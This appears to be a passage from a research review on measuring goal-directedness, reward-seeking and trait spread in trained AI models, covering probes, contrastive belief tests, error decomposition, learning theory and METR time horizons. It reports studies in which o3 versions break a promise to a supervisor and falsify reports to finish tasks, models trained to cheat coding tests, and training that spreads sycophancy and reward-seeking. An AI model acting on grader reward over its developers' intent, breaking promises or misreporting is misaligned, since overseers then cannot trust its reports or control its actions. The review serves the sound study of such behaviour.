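They also trained small networks, called probes, to read information from the model's activations. Before the model began reasoning, a probe could identify what was in each square about 70 per cent of the time. It tended to mark several squares near the goal as the goal, but its best single guess was on average less than two squares away, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the contents of the grid were harder to decode, but a probe for planned steps got the first step right 66.5 per cent of the time, up from 41.5 per cent before reasoning.

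Arghal and colleagues used these decoded maps to test whether the model's wrong steps made sense given an inaccurate map. About 58 per cent of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Some of this would happen by chance, since at least one of the four possible steps is right on any map. Overall, the decoded maps explained the model's steps slightly less well than the real grids did, perhaps because the probes blur the positions of the model and the goal.

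It is also uncertain whether the model uses the information that the probes decode. The experimenters replaced the model's activations with activations from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. This changed the model's choice of step only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

### Whether a model aims to please its grader

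Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores each output and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. As in the experiment where the mouse's ice changes direction, they check whether behaviour changes when its consequences do. They train one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy gets documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes code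 in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking.

The documents need to describe conflicting preferences for the grader and the users. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please users.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method nearly always identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of coding tasks. They attribute this to the model's training, since the model had favoured the grader at the start. This is plausible, and the training did move the model towards users, but the result makes a score near zero hard to interpret.

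They then applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but breaking the promise is the way to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| | Grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty |
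|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

For the early version, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task as when it supposedly rewarded honesty. For the late version, they were about 68 times as high. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the late version break the promise less often. The documents about rewarding task completion had little effect, since it broke the promise nearly as often before reading any documents. A similar gap appeared in a test that tempts the model to falsify reports.

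The late version also sided with the grader more than the early one did in harmless matters of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. The increase was clear on some sets but small or uncertain on others. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, which makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

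Højmark and colleagues' method also passed a test on versions of two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. If reward-seeking is a general trait, these versions should follow the grader's preferences more than the originals did, even on a matter as trivial as how to write a loop. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The prediction could have failed, since a model might learn a few tricks for cheating without becoming more likely to follow graders' preferences in general.

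### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what models do when they fail. A model with the wrong goal should make the same mistake again and again, while a muddled one should make different mistakes each time. Statisticians can split error accordingly:

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. The measure, which the paper calls error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance.

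Hägele and colleagues ran several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, at least 30 times on most questions. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, but the pattern remained when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were similarly accurate. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though not consistently. They concluded that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

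Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, behaves oddly when there are only two outcomes. It always equals the success rate, so a more reliable mouse has more incoherent errors. If reaching the cheese counts as 1 and missing it as 0, the right answer is always 1, and a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time averages 0.8. Its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.16, so variance makes up 80 per cent of its error. For a mouse that succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the share is 99 per cent.

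In the critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the writer RobertM objected that this technical meaning has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "incoherence". A model that made almost no errors would still count as incoherent if nearly all of its error were variance, and RobertM asked why that should reassure anyone that the model would not pursue harmful goals. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. Another, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, defended the measure, arguing that if such a model did pursue a wrong goal, its efforts would at least not be consistent from one run to the next.

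That defence works only if the training objective was right. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had well-specified objectives. They expect bias to dominate where the objective is wrong, because a more capable model will follow the wrong objective more exactly. The late version of o3 may be an example, if its training rewarded finishing tasks more reliably than it rewarded honesty.

### Whether the scores agree and what they predict

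These studies had no model in common, so their scores can't be compared directly. The mouse example shows how the scores could conflict, assuming each mouse could always find the cheese if it tried.

| How often the mouse reaches the cheese | Everitt's ratio | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20% | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0% | −1 | 0 |

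The two scores rank the mice in the same order, although one is meant to measure the pursuit of a goal and the other a kind of incoherence. The scores are less closely related when there are many ways to be wrong. Reward-seeking differs from both, and a model that pursues only its grader's reward could score 1 on Everitt's ratio whenever the grader rewards what the prompt asks for.

Many other criteria compete with these. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026) surveys ways to evaluate agents in 28 tables. For goal-directed behaviour, it includes a five-level scale of goal complexity, the percentage of tasks completed, and ratings from 0 to 4 for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. Its section on the subject includes neither MEG nor Everitt's ratio. Everitt and colleagues wanted to avoid measures like the percentage of tasks completed, because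 they mix effort with ability. The survey uses "coherence" to mean consistent reasoning, which a model could have while making the same mistake every time.

The evidence that these scores predict behaviour in other settings is uneven. Xu and Rivera's classifier carried over from one set of maths problems to another. Everitt and colleagues found similar rankings on different tasks, but every task used the same simulated blocks. They would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. The reward-seeking score has the best record so far, since it identified models that other people had trained to cheat.

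*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derives bounds on how it will behave in a new environment. Observers who have only the agent's past behaviour can't predict its actions more precisely than these bounds allow. In Arghal and colleagues' summary of the result, differences between the agent's internal model and the real environment, and changes in the environment itself, limit what observers can infer about its goals.

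Suppose a lamp has always stood next to the cheese, and a mouse has gone there every time. The mouse may be following the smell of the cheese, or it may have learned that cheese is found near lamps. An experimenter could find out which by moving the lamp to the other side of the fork, much as Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about its grader. But the experimenter would first have to suspect that the lamp mattered.

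## Other quantities computed on trained networks, 2023 to 2026

Some alignment researchers compute quantities on trained networks without first defining "agent" or "goal". They start from mathematical theories of learning, prediction or selection. Three of these theories lead to something anyone can look for in a real network.

### The local learning coefficient

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. Usually many settings of the weights give the same loss. Classical statistics mostly assumes a single best setting, so the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models with many.

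The local learning coefficient is the exponent λ that describes how the volume of low-loss settings around a minimum of the loss shrinks as less extra loss is allowed. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ when ε is small. Halving ε means that specifying a setting within this region takes about λ more bits. Like Boltzmann's entropy, the coefficient comes from counting possibilities.

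If a network has one weight, w, and its loss is w², the loss stays below 0.01 when w is between −0.1 and 0.1. Making this limit on the loss 100 times smaller makes the range of w 10 times narrower. Since 10 is 100 to the power 1/2, λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range becomes only about 3.2 times narrower, and λ is 1/4. In a classical model with d weights, λ is always d/2, so it depends only on the number of weights. In a neural network it is usually lower, because many changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

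The coefficient matters because of Watanabe's formula for free energy, which measures how poorly a region of weights accounts for the data. After n examples,

free energy ≈ n × loss + λ log n.

A learner that uses Bayes' rule favours the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a simple solution has a λ of 10 and a complex one has a λ of 50, but the complex one's loss is 0.02 lower. After 1,000 examples, the complex solution's lower loss reduces its free energy by 20 relative to the simple one, but its higher λ raises it by 276, so the learner favours the simple solution. After 100,000 examples, the reduction is 2,000 and the increase is 461, so the learner favours the complex one. The preference switches at about 20,000 examples. The theory therefore predicts sudden moves from simple solutions to more complex and accurate ones.

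Developers, however, train networks with stochastic gradient descent rather than Bayes' rule. This method adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the loss on a random sample of the data, so only experiments can show how well the prediction holds for networks trained this way.

### Estimating the coefficient in a transformer

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues, in *Quantifying degeneracy in singular models via the learning coefficient* (2023), instead let the weights wander at random near their trained values, while pulling them towards low loss and back towards the starting point. Their estimate is

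λ ≈ (n ÷ log n) × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained weights).

If the loss is w² and we ignore the pull back to the start, the average rise in loss is log n ÷ 2n, so the formula gives exactly 1/2. For w⁴ it gives 1/4. The method also performed well on deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network for which mathematicians know the true values.

Estimates for ordinary networks are less reliable. If training stopped before the loss reached a minimum, the random steps may lead to weights with a lower loss, and the estimate can then be negative, although a volume exponent cannot be. The estimate also depends on the size of the steps and the strength of the pull. Researchers therefore tend to trust comparisons between estimates made with the same settings more than any single value.

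Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), tracked the coefficient while training a small language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the curve levelled off, then used separate tests to find what the model had learned in each. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then learned common longer phrases, and later formed the parts of a circuit that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Many of the boundaries were hard to see in the loss alone. The coefficient mostly rose, but it dipped slightly while the first part of the circuit formed, so learning something new does not always raise it.

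Urdshals, Lau and colleagues provided an independent check in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) by compressing language models from the open Pythia family with methods such as rounding their weights. A model's estimated coefficient correlated closely with how far they could compress it. Researchers have since extended the theory to reinforcement learning. In a small gridworld, an agent's regret, the reward it loses by not following the best policy, dropped in sharp steps as the coefficient rose.

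All of this concerns how complex a solution is and when it changes. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether the coefficient can predict sudden changes in a model's capability or honesty. Even if it reliably signalled such changes, it would not show whether the model had become more or less honest. Overseers would need other tests to find out what had changed, as Hoogland and colleagues did.

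### The geometry of belief states

Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since the 1980s, studies what a predictor must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Suppose the cheese stays on the same side from one trial to the next with probability 0.9, and an observer sees only which way the 80 per cent mouse turns. After one left turn, the observer should believe with probability 0.8 that the cheese is on the left. The cheese may then move, so the probability that it is on the left in the next trial is 0.74. A second left turn would raise this to 0.92, and a right turn would lower it to 0.42.

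These probabilities are the observer's belief states. Each belief state is a point on a line if there are two hiding places, or a point in a triangle if there are three. In the triangle, the possible sequences of observations produce a pattern of points that anyone can calculate from the rules of the game.

The theory also defines a quantity called statistical complexity, which is the entropy, in bits, of the states that an ideal predictor has to tell apart. A sequence of fair coin tosses has a statistical complexity of 0, because remembering earlier tosses doesn't help predict the next one. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has a complexity of 1 bit, because the predictor must remember where it is in the cycle. The order is reversed for Shannon's entropy per symbol, which is 1 bit for the coin tosses and 0 for the alternating sequence.

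Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested the geometry in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol from a hidden machine with three states. The belief states for this machine form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Because there are infinitely many belief states, the statistical complexity is infinite, and the shape is more informative than that number. They then fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle of beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, which became clearer as training went on.

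The experimenters chose the map to fit, but it had far fewer adjustable numbers than there were sequences to place, and a linear map can only stretch, rotate, shift or flatten what is already there. The hidden machine determined the fractal, so the experimenters could not adjust it.

A second test used a machine that produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first digit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor must remember it to predict the third. The network represented such cases differently even when they implied the same prediction for the next digit. In this test the belief states were spread across several layers.

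A transformer processes a whole sequence in parallel, whereas Bayes' rule updates a belief one observation at a time. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), by Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, adapted the equations to parallel processing and predicted the distorted patterns in a transformer's first layer. *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026), also by Shai and colleagues, considers worlds made of several separate parts. Representing every combination of five parts with three states each would take 242 dimensions, but representing each part separately takes 10. The networks used the separate form when the parts were independent. Early in training, they tended to use it even when it made their predictions worse.

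Of the three theories, this one has made the most precise prediction that could have failed. But the experimenters had built the hidden machine themselves, and nobody knows the one behind ordinary text. Belief states also describe a network's predictions rather than its goals. Similarly, knowing where a mouse believes the cheese is doesn't show whether the mouse will run towards it or away from it.

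### Which traits spread in training

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), changed its priorities in 2026 and now mainly studies how training could produce scheming. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that evaluations of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for calculating which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij wrote the paper with colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

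A paper from the previous month gives a simple equation for the same kind of change. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible answers as a population. Each answer has a trait score s, and a training step multiplies its probability by a factor ω. They derived

change in average trait = covariance of ω and s + average of (ω × change in s).

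This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The second term is zero if an answer's score stays the same throughout training.

Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhiking" for an effect in which training makes an unrewarded behaviour more common because it occurs more often in rewarded answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to questions that each include a hint from the user, and training rewards only correctness. Of the 50 correct answers, 40 agree with the hint, and of the 50 wrong ones, 20 do. If one training step makes each correct answer 10 per cent more likely and each wrong one 10 per cent less likely, agreement with the hint rises from 60 per cent to 40 × 1.1 + 20 × 0.9, or 62 per cent. If 30 answers of each kind had agreed with the hint, agreement would have stayed at 60 per cent.

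They trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with hints that were right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. To measure sycophancy, they compared how often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it with how often it chose the same answer when the hint suggested a different wrong one. Over 100 training steps, the change they estimated from the equation closely matched the change measured in separately sampled answers.

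The equation must hold, because it follows from the definition of an average. The experiment tested whether a limited sample of answers is enough to estimate its terms. Calculating ω requires the model from after the training step, so the equation can explain a change but cannot forecast one without a further assumption about what training will reinforce. In a simulation with 8,192 combinations of prompt and answer, traits that tended to accompany good answers became more common and those that tended to accompany bad ones became rarer, as expected.

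Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward for its own sake. A trick that works in one environment out of 100 is reinforced only when that environment comes up, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of them. *Physics of RL* describes an earlier toy model with a similar result, in which reward-seeking can start out rarer and still take over if the training is varied enough.

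Van der Weij and colleagues verified their decomposition on several models and training pipelines. The forecast about variety is riskier than the decomposition. Existing measurements of reward-seeking test it only indirectly, because they compare models before and after training without changing how varied the training is. Their results also conflict, since later versions of o3 sided more with their grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

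If such forecasts hold up, developers could change their training before a bad trait spreads. They would still have to think of the trait and find a way to score it, and they could miss a rare one. A trait that appears in one answer in 100,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000 answers, but training could still make it common.

### METR's time horizon

The 50 per cent time horizon, the best-known number for tracking AI progress, has much less theory behind it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

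METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours and its odds of success halve each time task length doubles. Its odds on a 10-hour task are then 4 to 1, so it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For a user who needs that reliability, the horizon is therefore 10 hours instead of 40.

METR's first analysis, in 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is from 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year.

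The trend is more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error as large as the usual differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error hardly affects the doubling time, because it multiplies every model's horizon by about the same factor.

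Horizons also become harder to estimate as AI models solve most of the available tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent AI models by up to 20 per cent but affected earlier ones less.

Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, and then rose steadily. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

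The type of task matters as well as its length. In one part of the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so a horizon based on software tasks may overstate what a model can do elsewhere.

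Unlike many better-founded quantities, the time horizon has still supported a public forecast about the most advanced models, one that each new release could contradict. No theory explains why horizons should double at a steady rate, so nobody can calculate when the trend will end. For safety, the horizon helps people judge how much a model could do without supervision, but two models with the same horizon could differ completely in whether they do what their users asked for.
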